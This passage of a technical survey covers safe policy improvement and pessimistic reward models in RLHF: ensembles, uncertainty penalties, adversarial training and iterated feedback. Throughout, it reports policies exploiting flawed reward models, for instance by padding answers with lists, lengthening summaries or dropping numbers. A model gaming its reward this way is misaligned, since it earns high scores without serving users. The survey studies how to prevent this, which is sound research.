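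Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, is closer to the improvement rule because it estimates how much better one policy is than another. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is halfway between the lowest and highest plausible gains. Lazzati and Metelli call that estimate's worst-case error the uninformativeness of the feedback. For Y the plausible gains are −1 and 10, so the estimate is 4.5 and the uninformativeness is 5.5. Subtracting the uninformativeness from the estimate gives the worst-case gain, −1. If the uninformativeness is too large for any choice to be acceptable, the designers must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

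### Relative pessimism

With neural networks, designers cannot list the plausible models or count visits to every state. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set up a contest between a policy and a value function. They call the idea relative pessimism. Let f(s, a) be an estimate of the long-run value of action a in state s, and let f(s, q) be its average over the actions of policy q. The policy's score is

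L(q, f) = average over the recorded states and actions of [f(s, q) − f(s, a)].

For each q, training selects the f that minimises

L(q, f) + β × (inconsistency of f with the recorded rewards and transitions),

so that q looks as bad as possible compared with the baseline that produced the data. The policy is then adjusted to maximise its score against such estimates. Larger values of β tie f more closely to the data.

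A short proof shows that this is safe for every β ≥ 0. The true value function of q is consistent with the environment, so it incurs no penalty, and its score is proportional to the true gain of q over the baseline. The selected f gives q a score no higher than the true value function does, so the score never overstates the gain. If q copies the baseline, its score is zero for every f. The policy with the highest score therefore scores at least zero, so its true gain cannot be negative.

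Absolute pessimism, which is pessimism about the return itself, lacks this fixed point at zero. It improves on the baseline only with a well-chosen β, which is difficult to find from recorded data alone. With relative pessimism, designers can start at β = 0, where the method does not use the rewards and resembles imitation, and raise β gradually while monitoring the results. In one task, Cheng and colleagues' method beat the baseline for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism worked only in a narrow band. The proof assumes exact averages, a set of policies that includes the baseline, and a set of value functions that includes the true one for every policy in that set. A finite data set and an imperfect network add errors.

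Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, apply relative pessimism to preference data. For each policy, their algorithm searches for a reward function and an environment model that make the policy's gain over a reference policy small, with a penalty on each for departing from the best fit to the data. The reward penalty depends only on the difference in reward between the two runs in each comparison, so an arbitrary offset in the reward has no effect.

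After enough training, the method provably produces a policy that falls short of the one that generated the data by at most an amount that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. This limits how much worse the new policy can be but does not guarantee that it will be better. The bound also grows if the environment model is less accurate in the situations that intermediate policies visit, which can happen even with good data about the baseline. On eight simulated robot tasks, the method was competitive with existing ones.

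### Competing with an expert

Comparison with a baseline can also reduce the amount of search that learning requires. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers rewards from an expert's demonstrations. A common approach is a game in which one algorithm repeatedly proposes a reward that gives the expert a higher return than the learner, and the learner responds with the optimal policy for that reward. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that finding the optimal policy takes unnecessary search, because the expert only has to outscore the learner under the proposed reward, not be optimal. If the reward is at one unknown end point of a tree with 20 two-way choices, a learner looking for the optimum may have to search more than a million end points in every round.

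They require the learner only to keep up with the expert, on average, over the sequence of proposed rewards. Their theorem for T rounds with runs of H steps is

expert's true return − learner's true return ≤ (learner's total shortfall)/T + H × (proposer's total regret)/T.

The learner's shortfall is how far it falls below the expert under the proposed rewards. The proposer's regret is how much worse its rewards separated expert and learner than the best fixed reward would have. Since the true reward is one the proposer could choose, the learner's average disadvantage under it cannot exceed that under the best fixed reward. If total shortfall and total regret both grow more slowly than T, the learner's true return approaches or exceeds the expert's. To keep the search near useful states, Ren and colleagues train on a mixture of the learner's experience and the expert's demonstrations. On a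 set of simulated control tasks, this needed considerably less interaction with the environment than standard methods.

The theorem guarantees that the learner can match the expert, but not that it can surpass the expert. This is because the theory allows the proposer to use the negative of any reward that it can use. A gain over the expert under one reward is then an equal loss under another, so no policy can have a positive worst-case gain. The learner can guarantee a gain of zero at most, by behaving like the expert. To guarantee more, designers need evidence that excludes some of the rewards under which the improvement would be a loss.

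### Missing rewards and bad baselines

None of these guarantees holds if the true reward lies outside the plausible set, but the possible loss is limited if some plausible reward is close to the true one. If the two differ by at most η in every state and action, the errors add up over a run to at most η/(1 − γ) in each policy's return. The true gain is therefore at least the worst-case gain minus 2η/(1 − γ).

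A missing consideration is much more serious. Suppose the traffic engineers allow every weighting of highway speed and fuel use but forget the time cars spend waiting on the ramps. Blocking the ramps might then be an improvement under every reward in their set, and so meet the criterion. Huang and colleagues' method does not protect against a feature that nobody listed. It can handle a listed feature that is missing from the demonstrations, because that feature's weight stays uncertain and the worst case treats it as harmful.

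Designers can make such omissions less likely by adding more rewards to the set. But each added reward can lower a policy's worst-case gain and never raise it, so eventually the baseline may be the only policy that passes.

Guaranteed improvement over a bad baseline provides little safety, since a policy can improve on harmful behaviour and still be harmful. Thomas and colleagues' test lets the user set the minimum performance above the baseline's, though the algorithm may then find no solution. With SPIBB, the new policy also never takes an action that the baseline never takes, however good the action is, because that action has a count of zero in the baseline's data. Collecting more data with the same baseline would not change this.

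The case for staying close to a baseline depends on how good the baseline already is. Laroche and colleagues tested this in random environments with 50 states. When the baseline's return was a tenth of the way from a random policy's return to the optimum, ordinary learning was safer and did better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious on small data sets. When the baseline's return was nine-tenths of the way, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs, apart from small losses that their theorem permits.

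Overrating the baseline can also remove the true reward from the plausible set. In Huang and colleagues' two-route example, the expert falls 20 points short of the best route under the second reward. If the designers had assumed the expert was within 15 points of the optimum, they would have ruled out that reward, even if it was the true one.

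## Pessimistic reward models for language models

Since listing plausible rewards or counting observations is impractical for a language model, research on RLHF estimates how uncertain the reward model is about a response and lowers the score accordingly. *From Curiosity to Caution* does this for best-of-n sampling in the simplest way, by ranking responses according to

estimated reward − λ × estimated uncertainty,

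where λ sets the degree of pessimism. The subtraction helps only if the estimated uncertainty is large where the reward model overrates a response. Most of the work lies in finding such an estimate.

### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models trained for the same task give a response very different scores, at least some of them are wrong about it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a group of such models, called an ensemble, and compared three ways of combining the scores:

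- the mean;
- the minimum, or worst case;
- the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose five reward models all give response A a score of 2, and give response B scores of 5, 5, 4, 3 and −2. B has the higher mean, 3, but its minimum is −2. Its variance is 6.8, so subtracting λ = 0.5 times the variance from the mean gives −0.4. A scores 2 under both of these cautious rules, so both choose A. This avoids an exploit if only the last model scores B correctly, but gives up a better response if the last model is wrong.

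Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and their policy had 1.4 billion. They also ran a version with a quarter of the preference labels reversed, because human annotators disagree about a quarter of the time. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples.

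With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30 per cent over the average single model, and by up to about 75 per cent with the noisy labels. The gold reward never declined under the two cautious rules, but it did under the plain mean when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which substantially reduced the gold reward.

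### The size of the penalty

Coste and colleagues found a good λ by trial. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one instead. They start from a probability distribution p over the reward r of each response, and imagine an adversary who may replace p with a worse distribution but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. The lowest total that the adversary can reach is the effective reward:

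effective reward = −β log(average of exp(−r/β) under p).

All three ensemble rules are versions of this formula. If p is normal, the effective reward equals the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The effective reward approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks towards zero.

The exact formula and the variance rule can differ a lot when the reward models disagree. Suppose eight of ten models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2, for a mean of 1.2. With β = 10, the formula and the rule both give about 1.1. With β = 0.25, the exact formula gives −1.6, but the variance rule gives −3.9, which is lower than any model's score.

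For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the strength of the KL penalty on the policy, so designers who halve the KL penalty would double the variance penalty. But the two penalties have different purposes and, as Hahami and colleagues acknowledge, need not be equal. The derivation also doesn't settle whether to be cautious at all. A Bayesian treatment of the same problem gives the same formula with the signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises the effective reward.

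The account is purely theoretical and takes the distribution p as given. With five ensemble members, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71 per cent of the variance. More members would reduce that error, but the estimate would still measure only how much the members differ.

### Errors that all members share

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested what makes an ensemble of reward models diverse. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Two tasks used human preference data, one for dialogue and one for summaries of online posts, and a third rewarded factual accuracy.

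Preference data determine only the differences between rewards, so the models' scores were not directly comparable. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons similar to their training data. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, including on responses that models with different pretraining rated much lower.

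In best-of-n sampling, a larger reward model preferred summaries chosen by ensembles with varied pretraining to the original policy's summaries in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning and 85.3 per cent for single models. All these ensembles used the plain mean of their members' scores, which usually did about as well as more cautious rules for combining them. Much of the benefit of an ensemble therefore seems to come from averaging out individual models' mistakes, and less from pessimism.

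Ensembles did not stop the policy from exploiting faults common to every member. Lists appeared in about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the dialogue data, but in about half of the policy's answers after reinforcement learning against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about borderline cases close to their training data but extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from that data.

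Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error mathematically. Let each of J reward models make an error c + u, where c is the same for all of them and u is independent for each. Then

variance of the ensemble's error = var(c) + var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Adding models shrinks only the second part of the error. Disagreement measures only that part, so an improvement margin based on it would omit the first part, which remains however many models are added. If both parts have variance 1 and the errors are normal, Afrin and Shihab's bound on how much the winner of 100 samples is overrated on average is 4.3 for one model and 3.4 for four, and it approaches 3.0 as more are added.

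Designers cannot use the scores alone to identify an error that all the reward models share. Adding some amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves every score unchanged. The scores can therefore be the same whether the models are right or all overrate lists, so designers need outside evidence to tell which is true.

In the example, four models reduce the variance as much as 1.6 independent ones would. Afrin and Shihab measured about 1.5 for a real panel of four. But they had to measure errors against another learned judge, whose independent mistakes would make the panel look more correlated than it is. Any mistakes the judge shares with the panel would not show up.

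### Thin data and confidence regions

An ensemble can miss even error that more data would remove. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first option with the second but only one of the first with the third. The third option has a 27 per cent chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, the reward that best fits the data places it infinitely far above the first, and a policy optimised on this reward always chooses it.

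With enough comparisons of every pair, the estimated rewards would converge to the true ones. Until then, every member of an ensemble fully trained on the same data would make the same mistake, whatever its random seed. Each member could instead be trained on a random resample of the data, like the three reward models in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026). Some members' samples would then lack the misleading comparison, so the members would disagree at least somewhat. Zhu and colleagues address the problem by gradually replacing the recorded preferences with the model's predictions during training, so that pairs with few comparisons have little influence.

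A more direct approach is to measure how much evidence the data contain about each response. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do this with a single reward model. Its last layer turns each response into a list of numbers, e, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The uncertainty is

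b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where the matrix M accumulates these features over all responses in the preference data, and b depends on the required confidence. If each option has a feature of its own, M simply counts how often the option appears, plus a constant. With the constant set to 1, the uncertainty in Zhu and colleagues' example is about 0.03b for the second option and 0.7b for the third.

Their method, AdvPO, doesn't subtract this amount from each response separately. It considers every set of last-layer weights inside the confidence region and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

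maximise over policies, minimise over weights: [average reward of the policy − average reward of reference responses] − KL penalty.

The minimisation has an exact solution. If g is the average of the policy's features minus the average for the reference responses, the worst-case gain is

estimated gain − b × √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

AdvPO's objective is the worst-case gain over a baseline, with the confidence region as the set of plausible rewards. The square-root term acts as the improvement margin. However, AdvPO maximises the gain instead of testing whether it is positive, and the baseline stays fixed during training.

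AdvPO is less cautious than a method that penalizes each response separately, because it treats the policy as a whole. Suppose the weight of one feature is uncertain, and the policy gives two responses equally often, one scoring +1 on that feature and the other −1. Penalizing each response separately would lower both rewards. But any error in the weight that overrates one response underrates the other by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the policy's average reward. AdvPO applies no penalty in this case if the reference responses average zero on the feature.

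The reference responses, which can be good human answers or outputs of the original model, limit the caution further. The penalty applies only to differences between the policy's features and theirs, so the policy is not penalized for features it shares with acceptable answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) relates its own method to a similar penalty, but uses the imitation stage instead of the preference data to determine which features are unfamiliar.

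Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on human preferences, then had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the responses. On summaries, AdvPO won 75 per cent of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 18 per cent. On dialogue, it won 31 per cent and lost 20 per cent, with the rest tied. AdvPO also beat a version that used the same uncertainty estimate but penalised each response separately, by 67 per cent to 30 on summaries and 36 per cent to 24.5 on dialogue.

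The reference responses may explain much of AdvPO's gain. When Zhang and colleagues added them to PPO without pessimism, AdvPO's lead on summaries shrank to 55 against 39. The reference responses were of high quality in the summary data but mixed in the dialogue data, where AdvPO's advantage was smaller.

The confidence region covers only errors in the last layer's weights. The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and includes a constant error term, which the method drops because it is the same for every response. If annotators share a mistake, more comparisons will shrink the region around a reward that repeats the mistake.

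### Penalising unsupported text

Any penalty on the reward can also distort the scores of responses that the reward model judges accurately. Dai and colleagues designed their behaviour-supported method to avoid this. It gives the reward model a second output, which predicts the next token as it would appear in the reward model's training data. In theory, a token counts as supported if its predicted probability is above zero. A language model's probabilities are never exactly zero, so in practice the method needs a small cut-off.

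The method then changes the value function:

- value of a supported token = immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next token;
- value of an unsupported token = the lowest possible return.

A policy that uses only supported tokens keeps its ordinary values. Dai and colleagues prove that repeated updates steadily improve such a policy until it is the best one that the data support. The proof covers improvement under the proxy reward, so whether it applies to the true reward depends on how accurate the proxy is for supported text. The proxy was more reliable there than elsewhere but still often disagreed with the gold model.

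In experiments, the method reached the highest gold reward with all three sizes of proxy. The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low, whereas it rose sharply under ordinary training as over-optimisation set in. Ensembles of four models still over-optimised in most cases.

The method cannot prevent a policy from exploiting the reward model with familiar kinds of text. For example, the dialogue data of Eisenstein and colleagues contained many lists, so the data would support every token a policy needs to write one. Dai and colleagues also note that their method assumes a well-trained reward model, and that one that learned the wrong preferences could still mislead the policy.

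### Training the reward model against its own exploits

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into the reward model before they train the policy. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to minimise

[score of the best-of-n winner − score of a reference response] + w × prediction error on the preference data.

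In each round, the algorithm draws up to 128 responses to a prompt and finds the one that the current reward model scores highest. It lowers that score relative to the reference response, as far as the preference data allow. An exploit that the data don't cover can lose its high score without making the model's predictions worse. If the response is good and the data contain similar ones, lowering its score would make the predictions worse, so the second term limits the change.

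Like the relative pessimism of Cheng and colleagues, this method is a game between a policy and its evaluator. Best-of-n simplifies the game because the highest-scoring sample is already the best choice available under a given reward, so the algorithm doesn't need to train a policy separately.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of any best-of-n policy that the data cover. The bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. They assume that the reward model can represent the true reward, which rules out systematic error shared by all models as the data grow.

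They tested PET on summaries with models of 1 billion parameters. A larger language model compared each summary with one written by a person. With 64 samples, best-of-n won 39.2 per cent of comparisons under the pessimistic reward and 32.0 per cent under the ordinary one. The results for PPO were:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
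| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy collapsed when trained on the ordinary reward but not when trained on the pessimistic one. A pessimistic reward could therefore replace the KL penalty in this experiment. But the best pessimistic policy was only 0.6 points ahead of ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, which gives little reason to think that moving further from the reference policy improved the summaries. The gain was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic policy scored 98.3 per cent and PPO with a KL penalty scored 91.8. The classifier that gave these scores had also supplied the preference labels.

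### Uncertainty and distance

A KL penalty measures how unusual a response is for the reference policy, which may have little to do with how accurately the reward model scores it. Suppose the reference policy rarely gives a certain kind of answer, but annotators have compared thousands of such answers and consistently prefer them. A KL or chi-squared penalty would be large for a policy that always gives this kind of answer, but a penalty on uncertainty would be small. Conversely, an answer may be common under the reference policy but absent from the preference data, perhaps because the data came from another model. Only the uncertainty penalty would then discourage the policy from giving it.

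In Dai and colleagues' experiments with KL penalties of various strengths, the gold reward began to fall at distances from the reference policy where their own method was still improving it. Staying close during one stage of training also doesn't guarantee safety in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* reports that models kept closer to the reference policy while training on fixed data can exploit the reward more when they later learn from new responses.

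Still, a limit on distance restrains the policy even where all the reward models are wrong but the estimated uncertainty is low, which no penalty based on that uncertainty can do. This may be why Coste and colleagues got their best PPO results by combining an ensemble with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the two complement each other. The more closely the estimated uncertainty matches the actual errors, the more of the KL penalty a designer can safely remove.

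### Does the uncertainty match the error?

Zhang and colleagues checked this during PPO training, with a gold model of 13 billion parameters. On both data sets, their last-layer estimate rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. The disagreement among three models of 3 billion parameters did not rise steadily on summaries, and using five models did not help. This is encouraging for the last-layer estimate, but the gap and the uncertainty both tend to grow during training, so part of the match may only reflect how far training had gone. Like other gold-model experiments, the test could not reveal faults in the preference labels.

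Other evidence is less favourable. According to Afrin and Shihab, an earlier study by Gleave and Irving found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Afrin and Shihab themselves used five reward models to compare six ways of selecting an answer to school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers per problem. Selecting by the mean reward gave a correct answer for 10.0 per cent of 120 test problems. Selecting by the minimum or by the uncertainty-penalised score gave 10.8 per cent, a difference well within chance. The policy was so weak that most problems had no correct candidate, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

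Afrin and Shihab also tried to put a guaranteed limit on an ensemble's error, including the error its members share. Their method needs two independent measures of quality, so that mistakes in one measure are not counted as mistakes of the ensemble. For the mathematics problems, they used the known answers and a held-out reward model. With 80 pairs of responses, the limit was too loose to exclude anything, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. On open-ended prompts, which have no known answers, the scores of two held-out judges from different model families had a correlation of −0.21. At least one of the judges must have been a poor guide to quality, but it is impossible to tell which from their scores alone.

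## Repeating the step with fresh feedback, and the cost in speed

A policy that passes a valid test is better than the one it replaces, but often only slightly. Designers who want a larger improvement have to repeat the step, and each candidate must then beat the last accepted policy. If they keep using the same reward model, a series of steps that all pass the test can still produce a bad policy.

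### A model of repeated steps

Suppose that a proxy gain of d brings a true gain of

d(1 − d/4),

where both gains count from the policy that wrote the reward model's training responses. The curve has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, although d is now a proxy gain instead of a distance. The designers accept an update if it raises the proxy reward by at least 0.5, and every update raises it by exactly that much. They can keep the first reward model throughout, or train an equally good one around each new policy.

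| Steps | Total proxy gain | True gain, same reward model | True gain, new reward model each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.63 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 |

With the same reward model throughout, all eight steps pass, but the true reward peaks after four, and after eight the policy is no better than the original. The reward model overstates the first step's true gain by only about 0.06. The overstatement grows as the policy moves away from the training responses. By the fifth step it is 0.56, more than the required gain of 0.5, so a step can pass even if it lowers the true reward.

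Using a new reward model for each step resets the error to zero at the start of that step. Three steps then gain 1.31, which is more than optimizing against the first reward model can gain at any distance. The total overstatement after k steps is k/16, compared with k²/16 when the first reward model is kept throughout.

These results depend on generous assumptions. The model puts no ceiling on true reward, so the policy can always improve. It also assumes that each new reward model is as accurate around the new policy as the first was around the original. Designers would have to check that accuracy every time. For example, the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues assumes that proxy and true reward are correlated over the behaviour of one base policy, and this correlation may not hold for the next.

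The most doubtful assumption is that a very small proxy gain is almost entirely a true gain. Suppose annotators like confident answers, correct or not, and this preference accounts for 90 per cent of every proxy gain. The true gain is then d(0.1 − d/4), so a step of 0.5 loses about 0.01. New comparisons from the same annotators would repeat the mistake, so the policy would get slightly worse in every round. Steps smaller than 0.4 would still help, but no step would help if the mistake accounted for the whole proxy gain.

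### The price of small steps

The best step in the model is 2, which gains 1 per round when the reward model is new. A step of 0.5 gains 0.44, so the cautious designer needs about 2.3 times as many rounds to gain the same amount.

That comparison takes the coefficient of 1/4 as known. If it is really 3/4, the large step of 2 loses 1 per round, while the small step of 0.5 still gains 0.31. A step of 1 would gain 0.75 with the lower coefficient and 0.25 with the higher one. If the designer thinks the two coefficients are equally likely, the average gain per round is 0.5 for a step of 1, about 0.38 for a step of 0.5 and zero for a step of 2. The smallest step is much better than the largest here, but it is not always the best choice under uncertainty.

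Caution also adds more work than the number of rounds suggests, because smaller gains are harder to confirm. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of human judgements, so if the judgements are equally noisy, confirming a gain of 0.44 with the same confidence as a gain of 1 takes about 5.2 times as many. With 2.3 times as many rounds, the total is about 12 times as many judgements. If human judgements are the main expense, designers have a strong reason to take the largest step they can trust.

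### Failures that add up

More rounds also bring more chances to accept a bad update. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of doing so and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 40 per cent over ten rounds and 69 per cent over 23. (Thomas's bound, which adds up the individual probabilities, holds without independence but is looser.)

To keep the total at 5 per cent over 23 rounds, designers can allow each test about 0.2 per cent. In the test of Sawarni and colleagues, this raises z from 1.64 to about 2.85, so each round needs three times as many observations to keep the same margin. Designers who don't know how many rounds they will run can spend half of the remaining allowance each time. The tests quickly become strict, since the tenth is allowed only 0.005 per cent.

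A false acceptance also lowers the standard for the next round, because the next candidate has to beat a worse policy. Designers can guard against this by keeping an earlier policy and comparing the latest one with it every few rounds. These comparisons need fairly few judgements if the steps have worked. In the model, four steps with new reward models gain four times as much as one step, so confirming the total gain takes a sixteenth as many judgements as confirming the gain from one step.

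### Iterated RLHF

Developers already repeat the stages of RLHF with new preference data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, proxies of 70 and 160 million, and a policy of 410 million. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better one. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran nearly every version eight times.

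In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large KL divergences, provided each round restarted from the original model. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, but for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

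The improvement could come from newer data or from more data. Training each proxy on all the comparisons so far worked best, but that makes the data both newer and larger. A version that used only the newest 1,000 comparisons still did much better than the first round, which had the same amount of data, and this suggests that newer data helps by itself. Keeping the old comparisons probably helped further by adding more data, since 1,000 comparisons were too few to train a useful proxy in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

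Keeping all the data increases the extra computation that small steps require. If every round adds one batch and trains a proxy on everything collected so far, ten rounds process 55 batches and 23 rounds process 276. The cautious designer who needs 2.3 times as many rounds would do five times as much reward-model training. Wolf and colleagues tried less computationally intensive ways of combining rounds, such as averaging the scores or parameters of successive proxies. With the smaller proxies, these did no better than using the latest proxy alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking their minimum performed nearly as well as training on all the data.

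Starting each round from the original model was the most robust. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered; its average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to its responses losing variety during prolonged training. Starting each round between the previous starting point and the last policy gave steady improvement, but it did not match restarting from the original model, and the worst runs did not recover.

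The experiment did not check whether each round improved on the current policy, so it did not test the improvement requirement. Every round ran for 6,000 steps even if the gold reward had already fallen, so the next round often started from a damaged policy. In the repeated-step model, this corresponds to taking a step of more than 4 and then treating the result as the new baseline. Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for designers who do not restart from the original model. Their results show the danger of building on an unchecked policy, but they don't show how well small, checked steps would have worked.

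Restarting limits how much a policy can gain, because each round has to cover the whole distance from the original policy again, under a somewhat better proxy. In the model, a single round with a coefficient of 1/4 can gain at most 1. To match the 1.31 gained from three small steps, the coefficient would have to fall to about 0.19. Better data may lower it that far, but with diminishing returns.

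The setting also favoured fresh feedback, because the same gold model labelled the comparisons and scored the policies. New comparisons could therefore correct any error the experiment could measure.

### When new training brings no new evidence

A new reward model may also be worse than the last. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes the loop as a game, because the policy generates the data that train the next reward model, which then shapes the policy. If a policy has settled on one kind of bad answer, for example, comparisons between its responses may contain few good alternatives. As a remedy, the paper proposes a penalty aimed at how sensitive the reward model's parameters are to retraining.

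Wolf and colleagues relate the same loop to performative prediction, the study of models that change the data later used to retrain them. In that theory, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. PPO generally does not meet this condition, because a small change in the reward can greatly change the best policy. Limiting how far the policy moves in each round should reduce the effect, although Wolf and colleagues do not analyse that case.

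New labels are expensive, so several methods update the reward model without them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it on the existing human comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's responses. It reports continued improvement where standard PPO stagnates. Retraining after every policy update would be ideal but impractical, so the method corrects the reward model only at intervals. The weighting makes better use of the existing comparisons, but it adds no information about what people think of responses unlike any in the data.

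*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a small part of the reward model at every training step. The method gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations. For each prompt, the reward model scores a group of responses, then trains on the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. In the paper's dialogue experiments, this raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points over the same reinforcement learning algorithm without the method. The reward model may therefore keep up better with changes in the policy's style. But because the labels come from its own scores, if it overrates confident wrong answers, they become examples of preferred responses, and further training can strengthen the error.

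*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the policy and reward model in turn, partly using comparisons between responses from successive policies. Training the reward model only on these comparisons made it slightly worse. Designers who count the later policy's response as better by default are assuming the improvement they want to verify. The repeated-step model requires fresh feedback to correct the reward with evidence that doesn't come from the reward itself, and none of these methods does this.

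### Moving the reference policy

Designers must also decide whether the KL penalty should measure distance from the original model or from the latest policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning with a fixed reference can stall even when the reward is correct.

Suppose a model gives the best response, with a reward of 1, one time in six. Half of the time it gives a response worth 0.9, and the rest of the time it gives one of a great many worthless responses. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which PPO and related methods developed, adjusts each response's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The second-best response is three times as common as the best, so its score rises about 2.2 times as much. The update raises the average reward but makes the best response less likely.

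Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case in which this decline, which they call coverage collapse, continues until the best response is exponentially rare. The algorithm then hardly ever samples it, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients, so more data would not help. A KL penalty towards the original model does not prevent it, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to come close to the optimum, and a weak penalty restrains the policy only after most of the decline has happened.

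Their remedy is to apply a strong penalty but reset the reference to the latest policy after each round. The ideal update in each round is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × reward),

where a smaller η means a stronger penalty. In the example, η = 1 raises the probability of the best response from 17 to about 22 per cent. Every other response loses ground to it, so it can never become rarer. After t such rounds the policy's shortfall from the highest possible reward is at most

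log(C)/(ηt),

where C is the average over prompts of one divided by the original model's probability of giving a best response. With C = 6 and η = 1, the policy comes within 0.1 of the maximum after 18 rounds.

Real training only approximates these updates. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that nearly the same bound holds if each round comes close enough to the ideal update. They also show that several practical algorithms can get this close with a manageable number of samples and gradient steps. Those complete guarantees cover only a simplified class of policies, with fixed features and a reward that is linear in them. They recommend solving each round's problem reasonably well, whereas practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps on each batch.

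Their theory supports small steps from the current policy as an efficient way to maximise a reward. It gives no protection if the reward is flawed. Writing p for the original model's probability of a response, the ideal updates lead after t rounds to

p × exp(tη × reward), up to a constant.

A single round with a penalty t times weaker would produce exactly the same policy as t rounds with a moving reference. Small steps with a moving reference therefore only delay over-optimisation. A fixed reference limits how far the policy can move, and resetting it removes that limit.

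The earlier example with options A, B and C (true rewards 0, 3 and 2, proxy rewards 0, 2 and 3) shows the effect. Starting from equal probabilities with η = 0.5, the average proxy reward rises in every round. The average true reward rises from 1.67 to 2.09 and then 2.19, but then falls to 2.16 and 2.11 and keeps falling toward 2. A rule that required a proxy gain of at least 0.2 per round would stop after the second round, when the average true reward is highest, because the third round gains only 0.16. But designers who did not know the true rewards could not have known to choose 0.2.

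If the designers train a new reward model for each round, the exponent contains the sum of all the rewards so far. A single round with the average of those rewards and a weaker penalty would produce the same policy. As in an ensemble, averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones.

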